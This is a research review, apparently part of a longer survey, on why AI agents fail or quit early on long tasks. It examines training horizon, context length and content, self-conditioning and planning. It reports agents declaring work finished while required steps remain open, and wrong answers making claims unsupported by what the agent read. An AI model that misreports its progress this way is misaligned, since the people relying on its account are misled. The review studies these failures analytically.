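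Increasing task length alone made training severely unstable. More steps gave the agent more chances to go wrong and made it harder to work out which earlier decisions had led to success or failure. Kim and colleagues then shortened the tasks in two ways, by giving the agent higher-level actions that combine several steps and by dividing the goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved performance. Agents trained on the shortened tasks could often handle longer versions without further training, and they did so better than agents trained without the shortening.

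Kim and colleagues found that agents trained on shorter tasks did better on the long versions than agents trained on longer tasks. This counts against the simple claim that short training causes failure on long tasks. The theory of Myers, Ji and Eysenbach gives reason to expect this result when each step of a long task resembles a step of a short one.

However, the comparison has two limits. First, the long training was unstable, so the experiment shows only that short training that worked beat long training that didn't. Stable long training might have done better than both. Second, Sudoku makes it easy to know when to stop, because the grid shows which cells are still empty. An agent building the 40-feature web application from the earlier example may have nothing similar to show what remains after feature 12. Success at longer Sudokus shows that an agent can keep choosing good moves, but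 it is much weaker evidence that the agent can tell when an open-ended job is done.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) measures step accuracy as Kim and colleagues do and tracks run length during training on Sudoku tasks. The agent gets a reward only for solving the puzzle. Under GRPO, runs gradually accumulated unnecessary turns, while under the paper's proposed method they stayed close to the shortest possible solution. Reinforcement learning on short puzzles therefore made runs too long rather than teaching the agent to finish quickly. A wrong move in Sudoku takes further turns to undo, so the extra turns may partly reflect mistakes.

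### Lengthening the training in stages

Several groups begin training with short tasks and lengthen them as the model improves. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) does this with school mathematics problems, chained so that each answer becomes a number in the next problem. In one chain, the amount a babysitter earns sets the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed for the wallet sets the number of pages in a letter. The model receives the whole chain at once and is rewarded only for the final answer. It has no tools to use or results to read, so the experiment tests long reasoning rather than agents.

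Before this training, their 3-billion-parameter model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains. It actually solved 35% and 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need skills beyond solving each part, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They write the chance of still being correct after step j as

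sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is the reliability of the extra skills needed at that step. When σⱼ is well below 1, a model can fail on long chains even if p is nearly perfect. For two-problem chains the figures imply a σ of about 0.5, although chaining also changes the numbers in the problems and may make some of them harder.

In one experiment, a model trained on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five. Its accuracy rose from 3.6% to 9.8% on five-problem chains and from 6.7% to 18.8% on four-problem chains. Training only on single problems improved accuracy on those but not on the longer chains. Training only on five-problem chains didn't help, because the model almost never earned a reward. Training on a uniform mixture of lengths with the same amount of computation didn't help either.

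The intermediate results are more informative about the training horizon. Training on chains of up to four problems had already raised accuracy on five-problem chains to 9.2%, before the model had trained on any chains that long. About nine tenths of the final gain at length five therefore came from training on shorter chains. Training tasks can be too short, since single problems did not teach the model to carry results forward, but they did not have to be as long as the test tasks to produce most of the gain.

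Motwani and colleagues also prove that training in stages can need exponentially fewer samples than training at full length from the start. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the task about once in 1,024 attempts, so it almost never receives a reward. If earlier stages have raised its accuracy on each of the first nine steps to 95%, it succeeds about once in three attempts, even with the tenth step still at 50%. By this argument, short episodes early in training make it possible to learn from long ones later.

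*R-Horizon* (2025) also chains existing problems, both to test reasoning models and to train them with reinforcement learning. Even the most advanced models did much worse on chained problems and struggled to divide their reasoning well among them. Training on chained problems improved this division. Among the reasoning studies, this result is the closest to the claim that training affects how much effort a model gives to each part of a long job. However, giving too little reasoning to a later problem is different from declaring the job done before reaching it.

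*KLong* applies staged training to real agents on much longer tasks. Its main test is PaperBench, in which an agent reads a machine learning paper and tries to reproduce the work in code. A full attempt can take about 12 hours and does not fit in the context window. The developers therefore split example runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet into overlapping pieces, each beginning with the task and the agent's reading of the paper. This keeps the later parts of a run in the training data, unlike the cuts in Dang and colleagues' experiment.

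Imitating the pieces raised the average run from 115 turns to 733 and the score from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with a time limit that increased at each stage then added 6.7 points. When a run reached the limit, a judge model scored the code as it stood. According to the earlier calculation, this kind of scoring gives an agent a reason to continue.

The sixfold rise in turns shows that training can greatly change how long an agent works, but not that the length of the examples caused the change. The new examples also came from a strong teacher and covered the same kind of task as the test, and the developers had used the judge's scores to help choose which runs to keep. Training on shortened versions of the same runs, as in Dang and colleagues' experiment, would separate the effect of length from these other influences. For the reinforcement learning stage, the equivalent comparison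 would be the same amount of training with one fixed time limit. The scaffold also prevents the agent from ending the task during the early part of a run, so the results give little evidence about whether the trained agent would otherwise have quit then.

### Short budgets and unfinished episodes

In reinforcement learning, developers can change the length of episodes without changing the tasks. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter web-search agent with a context budget of either 64K or 128K tokens. With the larger budget, training was more stable and 99.9% of runs ended in a valid answer, compared with 67% with the smaller one.

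If the first agent also had only 64K tokens when tested, many of the missing answers may come from runs that reached that limit. The untrained model gave a valid answer 87.6% of the time. If all three figures come from tests with the same token budget, training with 64K tokens made the agent less likely to give a valid answer. That would be evidence that short training does harm, although a missing answer is closer to a timeout than to premature completion.

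Increasing the token budget to 128K did not raise the reward during training until Nong and colleagues also hid all but the five most recent tool results from the agent. They also gave correct runs a bonus for each tool call, worth up to 15% of the reward for the answer. Although this is the reverse of a length penalty, the trained agent wrote about 6,100 tokens per run, compared with 9,900 for the untrained model. It also answered more questions correctly on all three test sets.

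In *Before the Rollout Ends*, by contrast, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ended every training attempt after a fixed number of turns. A judge model scored each unfinished attempt against a checklist for that task, and their 9-billion-parameter coding agent never received a reward for completing a task. The checklists were made in advance by comparing earlier successful and failed attempts. Checklist items might include finding the relevant code or recovering from a wrong idea.

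This agent solved 51.6% of real software bugs that it had not trained on, compared with 49.7% for one trained on full attempts with the usual test-based reward. Its training also used 53% fewer tokens. Yao and colleagues call the margin small, and some of their individual results vary by more than two points, so the two methods are best treated as equal. Even equal performance counts against the simple short-horizon explanation. If agents learned to stop early just because their training episodes ended early, an agent trained entirely on unfinished attempts should have done clearly worse.

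The result fits Pardo and colleagues' analysis of time limits, because the judge's score is meant to estimate what a cut-off run would have earned if it had continued. The estimate is rough, since it agreed with the real test results on only about 60–65% of pairs of attempts, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment changed both the reward and the episode length, so a better reward may have made up for some harm from the shorter episodes. Fixing a bug is also a much shorter task than building 40 features.

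### What else grows with the episode

Longer episodes usually contain more training material. In Dang and colleagues' main experiment, all four models made two passes through the same runs, so the models given longer cuts learned from more tokens and trained up to five times as long. The extra training may explain some of the rise from 78 to 111 successes. A matched experiment would give the 4K model more short examples until it had learned from as many tokens as the 12K model.

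Longer episodes also fill more of the context window. A model trained on short histories may read long ones badly, lose track of the remaining work and stop early. Training on longer episodes would fix early stopping whether it came from this problem or from a learned habit of finishing quickly. Nong and colleagues' flat reward curve shows how closely episode length and context are tied, since the longer budget helped only once they removed old material from the context. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change the number of actions while keeping the amount of text in the window about the same.

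The tasks often change as well. For instance, KLong's examples came from a different kind of work than its starting model had trained on. Kim and colleagues' puzzles best avoid this problem because their rules stay the same at every length, but they resemble real projects least.

These findings may not generalize across model sizes. KLong has 106 billion parameters, while the models tested by Dang, Motwani, Nong, Yao and their colleagues have 3 to 9 billion. A small model may stop because it cannot produce the next useful step, and longer training examples would help by showing it one. A much larger model may already be able to produce that step, so the same change in training could have a smaller effect on it, or affect only whether it stops.

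## Experiments that change what the agent has in its context

Longer training episodes give a model both more text to read and more decisions to make, so experiments on training length have trouble separating their effects. Other researchers hold the model and the task fixed, change the text in the context window, and see whether performance changes. With the 40-feature web application, one copy of the agent could start feature 13 with the whole record of the first 12 in its context, and another with only the feature list and the current code. If only the first copy stopped early, the text in its context would be part of the cause, because both copies had the same training.

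An experimenter can vary the amount of text, its relevance or its position, but it is hard to vary only one. Adding relevant material gives the agent more work, and removing irrelevant material indirectly shows the agent what matters. *LUMINA* (2026), for instance, describes an intervention that replaces the old history with a compact, accurate summary of the current state. This removes distractions, but it also does the agent's record-keeping for it.

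### Length without extra work

The effect of input length is easiest to isolate with single questions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly and the input was well within their claimed limits. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence was placed immediately before the question, so neither failure to find the evidence nor its distance from the question explains the drop. The paper proposes asking the model to recite the evidence before answering, so that it can work from a short text.

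Those models answered one question at a time and had no run to cut short. *AgentLongBench* (2026) uses generated records of agents interacting with an environment. Accuracy dropped sharply as the episodes grew longer. Models also did worse when the answer was inside dense tool logs, even at the same total length, and they struggled to track facts that changed over many steps. The number of tokens in the window is therefore only a rough guide to how much the context will hurt an agent's performance.

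### The same request in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the wording of 15 office and data tasks fixed and enlarged the environment around them. In one task, the agent collects exam details from emails and a course website and enters them in a spreadsheet. The larger versions have more courses and emails. The size of an environment is the number of tokens an agent would need to read. Each model made 75 attempts at each size.

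| Size of the environment (tokens) | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

All three models date from late 2025, so newer ones may hold up better. Claude's results partly reflect limited context space, because its window held 200K tokens and the scaffold dropped the oldest text once the window was full. Gemini's success rate fell by two thirds between the 8K and 128K environments. Running out of space can't explain that drop, because Gemini's window held more than a million tokens and its average run in the 128K environment was only 101K tokens long.

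Zeng and colleagues intended to isolate the effect of context length, but a larger environment also gives the agent more work. Each extra email is another chance to make a mistake, so compounding errors could produce a similar decline even if the growing context did no harm.

The runs contain some evidence of early stopping. For most models, the number of tool calls levelled off once the environment reached 96K tokens, although there was still more to read. Zeng and colleagues describe the agents as becoming "impatient". In one run, an agent had to list every product in an online shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 products, found no match, assumed it had seen the whole catalogue and stopped, but the shop had more than 200. The long tool output may have caused this premature completion, but an agent trained only on small catalogues might make the same mistake. The paper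 doesn't report how often such stops occurred at each environment size.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the 15 tasks, also reports that most models succeeded less often in runs with overlong tool outputs. The paper suggests that models may end tasks before exploring enough. The link between long outputs and failure is only a correlation, since tasks that produce long outputs may also be harder in other ways.

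Zeng and colleagues then tried several remedies in the 128K environment. Deleting old tool results raised success by at most 2.7 percentage points, or two attempts out of 75. But for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the deletion began only after 200K tokens, and their runs without it averaged 141K and 101K tokens. Many runs probably never triggered it, so the small gain is weak evidence about whether old results do harm.

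Letting the agent write a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result worked better. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and that of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, from 10.7% to 24.0%. The gain may come from putting less text in the context, or from using a program that loops through every page of a catalogue, which prevents the agent from stopping after the first page.

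Another remedy was to tell the model after each tool call how much context it had left. Developers' reports of context anxiety suggest that this could make a model hurry to finish. DeepSeek's runs did get shorter, from 191K to 149K tokens on average, and its success rate fell to 4.0%. But GPT-5.2's runs grew from 141K to 617K tokens, and its success rate rose slightly to 41.3%.

### Irrelevant history

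The fall in web-agent success from 40–50% to below 10% that Albayaydh and colleagues cite comes from *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They split each of 56 web tasks that an agent had already completed into two parts, so that the second made sense only with information from the first. The first part might ask for hotels near a particular airport and the second for restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the history reached a set length between 25K and 150K tokens.

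With no unrelated history, GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the tasks and o4-mini 46.2%. With 150K tokens of unrelated history, GPT-4.1 fell to 2.7% and o4-mini to 21.2%. A fall below 10% therefore doesn't generalize even to all four models in this experiment.

Some of the fall may also come from the page the agent started on rather than from length. When Chung and colleagues inserted unrelated tasks, they also moved the browser to the page where the last of those tasks had ended. The agent then had to find its way back to the right website before it could start, which it did not have to do in the baseline. A better baseline would have moved the browser to the same page without adding any history.

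Across all history lengths, the agent chose to stop before completing the required steps in 24% of Claude 3.7's failed runs, 16% of Llama 4's, 8% of GPT-4.1's and 4% of o4-mini's. Nearly all the other failed runs hit the step limit, because the agent was either repeating an action that didn't work or making slow progress. Irrelevant history made the agents fail more often, but the mix of early stops and step-limit failures showed no clear trend as the history grew.

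The early stops that did occur often involved forgotten details. One agent, asked to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas on a particular company's website, returned to the right site but ran only a general cruise search before ending the task. In the worst case, an agent mistook the last unrelated task for its own and concluded that it had finished. Similar confusion caused many of the runs that hit the limit. GPT-4.1 never returned to the right website in 72% of all its runs, and agents that did not return usually continued with the last unrelated task.

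Chung and colleagues also tried a remedy that left the unrelated history in place. Before each action, the model summarized the parts of the history that mattered for the current request. This modestly improved performance for all three models tested at 150K tokens.

Albayaydh and colleagues also cite *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that coding agents deteriorate faster and faster as their conversations grow. But *LoCoBench-Agent* lists "remarkable long-context robustness" among its main findings. The agents' comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 as the codebases grew from 10K to 1 million tokens.

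This isn't good evidence against context degradation either, because the agents rarely had much of the codebase in context. They usually started with little more than an introductory file and a list of file names, and the scaffold began compressing text once the context window was 40% full. The comprehension score also averages measures such as the variety of tools used and the consistency of variable names, and an agent could score well on these without finishing its task.

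### Search agents with less text in view

*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee et al., 2025; presented at ICML 2026) examines how three existing web search scaffolds fail on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions. The first, ReAct, adds the text of ten web pages to the context after every search, and it usually ran out of context space. The second, Search-o1, summarises the pages first, and most of its failed runs reached the limit on tool calls. The third, from Hugging Face, has a manager agent that delegates to a search agent. It often gave a wrong answer before reaching any limit, and in 10% of runs it used no tools.

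Yen and colleagues attribute all of these failures to poor context management. This is convincing for ReAct and plausible for Search-o1, which uses many calls on pages it doesn't need. It is less convincing for the Hugging Face scaffold, whose manager, they observe, fails to use the search agent over several steps. An agent that answers without searching has hardly any text in its context to confuse it. Yen and colleagues suggest that the scaffold's elaborate prompts may discourage tool use.

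Their own scaffold, SLIM, separates searching from browsing. A search returns only titles, URLs and short snippets. The agent then chooses a page to open and receives the section most relevant to its query. Every 50 turns, the model summarises the whole run so far, and the summary replaces the old text.

With OpenAI's o3 as the model, SLIM answered 56% of the BrowseComp questions, while Search-o1, the best open-source alternative, answered 48% at a similar cost. SLIM also led by 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and by 15 and 26 points on two other sets. It needed about a sixth to a quarter as many tool calls. With GLM-4.7 Flash, a smaller open model, the BrowseComp score rose from 7.7% to 17.3%.

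The summaries explain only part of SLIM's performance. When limited to 50 turns, too few to trigger a summary, SLIM with o3 already scored 44.7%, compared with 17% for o3 without tools. Tripling the limit raised the score to 56%, but this gave the agent more turns as well as summaries. The content of the summaries also matters. When Yen and colleagues tested GLM-4.7 Flash and simply discarded the old text, the results were much worse on BrowseComp and one other benchmark and slightly better on the remaining three.

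It isn't clear whether SLIM reduced early stopping, because Yen and colleagues counted early stops for the older scaffolds but used other error categories to compare them with SLIM. The closest category is abstention, in which the agent says it could not find the answer. SLIM abstained on 27.7% of the questions and Search-o1 on only 4.3%. Yen and colleagues treat abstention as undesirable because an agent could keep searching instead. SLIM averaged 75.9 of its 150 allowed tool calls, but this doesn't show that it gave up early, because the abstaining runs could all have used the full 150 if the others averaged about 47.

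When agents using SLIM answered wrongly instead of abstaining, 19% of their claims had no support in the pages they had read, compared with 47% for Search-o1. Together with the rise in abstentions, this suggests that SLIM made agents more honest about failure, whether or not it made them more persistent. In a smaller test with o4-mini, summarising every 25 turns instead of every 50 reduced the average number of calls from 54 to 35, so a shorter context does not necessarily make an agent work for longer.

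### Short training and two views of the same task

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) varies both the length of training tasks and the contents of the context in the same set of experiments. The agents carry out workflows of 4, 8 or 16 steps on small tables. Each step sorts or filters the rows of a table, selects columns or changes the numbers, producing a new table that later steps may need. At every turn, the agent chooses between two recipes, one for the correct next step and one for another step in the same workflow, and writes the tool call. It may make up to twice as many calls as the workflow has steps. A wrong call counts towards this limit but leaves the tables unchanged.

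In the full view, the agent sees the contents of every table produced so far. In the compact view, it sees the contents of only the tables that the correct next step uses, and only the names of the others. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen models to imitate correct actions. The main results are for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | View in the test | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
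|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4-step workflows | Full | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4-step workflows | Compact | not reported | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Same length as the test | Full | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

A model trained on 4-step workflows fails completely at 16 steps, while one trained on 16-step workflows nearly always succeeds. But the model trained on 4-step workflows does just as well, with no further training, when given the compact view, which has less text. A developer who tried only longer training would see what looks like a clear training-horizon effect and could wrongly conclude that the model had been unable to carry out long workflows.

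Compounding errors do not explain the failure. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues restored the correct tables before every decision, so earlier mistakes could not affect later ones, directly or through self-conditioning. From the fifth step on, the model trained on short workflows still made the correct call 50.4% of the time in the full view, no better than guessing between two recipes, and 98.3% of the time in the compact view.

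Longer tasks also put the model in situations it never saw in training. In a 4-step chain, the agent has produced at most three tables before its last decision, while in a 16-step chain it has produced 15. The compact view makes step 16 look much more like the steps the model trained on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the compact view also helped models that weren't trained on these workflows. On 16-step chains, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's successes from 0 to 16 out of 20, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 16 to 20.

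### Training in one view and testing in the other

Nie and colleagues next kept the length at 16 steps and trained separate copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter model in each view, using examples from the same workflows with the same correct actions. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each copy in both views on 50 new workflows.

| Training view | Test view | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
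|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Compact | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Compact | Full | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Full | Full | 45 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Full | Compact | 24 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The models trained in the compact view failed every time in the full view, even though they had practised workflows of exactly the test length. Training on long tasks is evidently not enough if the context looks different in deployment. The result was similar for a single pair of 8-billion-parameter models. The one trained in the compact view completed 49 of 50 workflows in that view and none in the full view, while the one trained in the full view completed all 50 in each view.

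Training on both views did not solve the problem. In a small pilot, a model trained half in each view completed all 10 workflows in the compact view but only 1 of 10 in the full view. Agents that developers train with an edited context may fail when a different scaffold gives them the full context.

### What the compact view gives away

A weakness of the experiment is that the compact view hints at the answer by showing the contents that the correct next step needs. Nie and colleagues checked how much this mattered by naming the relevant input in both views. The model trained on 4-step workflows then completed 7 of 20 long workflows in the full view, up from none, and 19 of 20 in the compact view. Knowing which input is relevant therefore helps, but it does not account for the whole difference between the views.

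Nie and colleagues also tried a view that shows only the two newest tables, regardless of which step is correct. For the model trained on short workflows, this raised the share of correct individual decisions from 72% to 92%. The model still completed only 4 of 20 workflows in one test and none in another, so much of the compact view's benefit may come from its hint about the correct step. But when they trained models on 16-step workflows in the newest-tables view, the models completed 38 to 44 of 50 workflows in that view and only 2 of 50 in the full view. Models can therefore fail after a change of view even when the view they trained on doesn't give away the answer.

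In a further control, the agent had to filter the current table at each stage if it contained a negative number and sort it otherwise. Both actions used the same table, so showing it gave no hint. Models trained in the compact view completed all 20 test runs in that view and none in the full view. Models trained in the full view did no better than chance in that view, which limits what this control shows about transfer from the full view to the compact one.

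The amount of text seems to have mattered little. Adding eight irrelevant tables to 8-step workflows raised the average input from 542 to 2,390 tokens, but the number of completed workflows fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20. These inputs are tiny compared with the 128K-token environments of Zeng and colleagues. Nie and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about unfamiliar or distracting content than about very long contexts. It is still unclear which content hurts performance, since the eight extra tables were also unfamiliar and did almost no harm.

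The training was supervised, with the correct action given at every step, so the experiments do not show what an agent would learn from rewards at the end of an episode. The agents were also given the recipes and did not have to remember anything, explore, or judge whether the work was finished. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained in the compact view was tested in the full view, it used up its 32 calls on each of the 50 workflows, so those failures count as exhausted budgets rather than premature completion.

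Nie and colleagues found a different pattern in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Training the 27-billion-parameter model in a compact view raised its individual decisions' agreement with a reference solution to 79% in the compact view and 77% in the full view. Completion rates were low in every combination. Models trained in the compact view completed 6 of 30 test runs in that view and 8 of 30 in the full view, so their performance did not collapse when the view changed. ScienceWorld's two views were built differently from those of the table workflows, and the table result may not hold for other tasks.

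In ScienceWorld, models trained only on short tasks completed 26 of 30 runs on new short tasks and 5 of 30 on long ones. Surprisingly, training on a mixture of lengths reduced total completions across short, medium and long tasks from 46 to 27 out of 90, even though it raised agreement with the reference actions from 70% to 82%. Length may not explain the drop, because long and short tasks in ScienceWorld are different kinds of task, and the two training conditions also differed in variety and in how the final model was chosen.

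### Unfamiliar states and long contexts

An agent that quits after 12 of 40 features may have learned to finish quickly, may be using a long text poorly, or may never have seen a project with 12 finished features and many more to build. Longer training episodes could fix any of these problems, so an improvement after longer training would not show which one had made the agent quit.

Results from a clean context can also be ambiguous about the cause. A language model can usually tell how long it has been working only from the text in its context window. If it has learned to wrap up after about 30 turns, removing the first 300 turns also removes the evidence that it has passed that point, so the agent may carry on only because the run looks new. A useful control would keep the clean context but state truthfully that the agent is on turn 300. If the agent stopped early again, that would suggest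 a habit tied to the length of the run, because one added line could hardly make the context harder to use.

The opposite control would train a model on short tasks whose contexts already contain long records of other work, so that it learns to work with a full context window without practising long tasks. If the model then kept going on long tasks, it would not have needed longer training episodes to learn to do so.

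## Experiments that supply the plan or isolate the execution

An agent that stops after 12 of 40 features may be unable to plan the thirteenth. An experimenter can test this by giving it a detailed plan for the remaining work, including the files to change and the commands to run, and seeing whether it finishes. A stricter test removes the need to plan by having the agent repeat one simple step.

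### Execution with nothing left to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) reduces the long task to adding up numbers. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the experimenter names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs.

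The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first.

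Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Carrying forward a wrong total therefore can't explain the fall. The models got worse at the step itself, either because the context had grown longer or because it now contained their own mistakes.

### Separating length from earlier mistakes

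To test whether accuracy falls because of the task's length or because of earlier mistakes in the history, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any drop between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. If accuracy at turn 100 drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes must be responsible for the additional drop, because the number of turns has not changed.

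Both the length of the task and earlier errors reduced accuracy. Even after a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so greater size largely removed the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

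The result for the largest models also shows that unfamiliar length was not the obstacle for this simple step. If they failed at turn 100 because their training horizon was too short, they should have failed there whatever the earlier answers were. The smaller models' decline after a correct history is harder to interpret, since it could come from context degradation or from too little training on long exchanges.

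### What reasoning changed

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which reinforcement learning has trained them to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate as the number of earlier errors increased.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards task success, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever is in its context. The set-up also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn more independently. If the first reason is right, training affects failure on long tasks through what it rewards, not necessarily through the length of its episodes.

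Other remedies were less reliable. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped it last longer, but this works because each total depends only on the previous one. An agent building a web application also needs older information. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

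Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. When 80% accuracy was required, the large models that answered directly could do at most six. Among 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176.

The experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it doesn't have to plan and can't quit. It can't show why agents quit, because the experimenter supplies every next word. Self-conditioning could still contribute to early stopping. An agent whose record lists several unfinished features as complete might be more likely to call the next one complete too, but the experiment did not test this.

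Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. These estimates are rough. The researchers searched for descriptions of repeated mistakes, but an agent can repeat a mistake simply because it never learned how to do the step.

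### Choosing an action by looking ahead

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents fail because they reason one step at a time, choosing the action that looks best now even though it may rule out success later. Their main tests use questions whose answers lie several links away in a graph of facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, an agent would move from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Every question comes with a part of the graph that contains a path to the answer, and the same move always has the same result. An agent therefore can't fail because the answer is missing or the environment is unpredictable.

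The experiments kept the model fixed and varied how it chose a move. The single-step method takes the move with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several partial paths but ranks them by the same kind of score. Lookahead simulates a short way ahead before choosing. FLARE, the paper's own method, simulates many short continuations, normally three moves deep, and uses a language model to compare them. It then uses the results to re-estimate the value of the first move, makes only that move, and plans again.

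| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell for a trap at the first move | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average position of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

A trap is a move with a high immediate score that leads to a bad outcome. Beam search selected traps even more often than the single-step method did, so considering more options doesn't help if the agent ranks them by the same immediate score.

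Wang, Wu and colleagues also forced the first move. All the strategies they compared performed equally well after a correct first move, and all of them failed after a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice causes much of the later failure. It also suggests that no strategy can recover from some traps, so failing to recover doesn't always mean that the agent failed to replan.

FLARE also improved the final answers. Across several models and two agent designs, average accuracy on the hardest set of questions was 59.8% with the single-step method and 71.8% with FLARE. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with FLARE beat GPT-4o with the single-step method in five of six comparisons. FLARE uses more tokens per move, but a larger token budget barely improved the single-step method's results, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

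### Whether training could cause the short-sightedness

Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the short-sightedness to step-by-step reasoning, not to the length of training. They support this with a proof in which an agent chooses between two moves. Move A has the higher immediate score but leads to nothing, while move B leads to a reward one move later. An agent that follows the score misses the reward, however large it is, while an agent that looks one move further finds it.

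The same problem occurs when rewards lie beyond the agent's lookahead. In the worst case, an agent that simulates k moves ahead in a task of H moves misses at least (H − 1)/(k + 1) rewards of the largest size, rounded down. For three moves of lookahead in a 41-move task, this bound is ten rewards.

The proof doesn't rule out a training cause, because it allows the score to contain no information about what happens later. Reinforcement learning can add that information. If the score of each move equalled the total reward that the best continuation would bring, the agent could choose one step at a time and still act optimally. An agent trained only on short episodes might lack this information about distant rewards.

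Some of the paper's results suggest that training can supply much of the gain from FLARE. On ALFWorld, a standard agent that reasons one step at a time succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning, which also reasons before acting, reached 77.4%. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that such an agent still can't properly revise its early commitments during a run, but the 0.4-point difference between it and the FLARE agent is weak evidence for that. They did not vary the length of the training episodes, so the comparison can't show whether longer ones would have helped.

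Two other findings make a short training horizon a less likely explanation for this particular failure. The single-step agents usually made their first mistake at the first or second move, which a 200-turn cap on training episodes could hardly explain, and simulating just three moves prevented many of these mistakes. The failures that remained despite FLARE's better planning came mainly from too little exploration and from poor control over when to end a run, including looping and stopping before reaching an answer.

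### Agents with and without a route

The graph tasks are short and require only one answer. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on longer jobs with several required outcomes. The agent acts as a patient's advocate in one of 47 simulated cases, each based on a real one. It may have to find out which insurer pays for a new walker, get a prescription, obtain the patient's consent to contact each office, and confirm that the walker has arrived. It can learn much of what it needs, including whom to call, only by asking the right party.

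The agent can take up to 150 actions and always sees how many remain. After each action, the software rebuilds a file of the facts, contacts and results so far, which makes forgetting a less likely cause of failure than in most agent tests. The agent can end the case at any time by calling the "finish" tool.

Fourteen models made three attempts at each case, and 1,053 of the 1,974 runs missed at least one required outcome. In 744 of these (71%), the agent called "finish" with required work still open. Only 219 reached the action limit. Of the runs that finished early, 97% included at least one action meant to change something in the case. The split between finishing early and reaching the limit varied by model. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 actions and never reached the limit, while Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, reached it in 54% of its runs.

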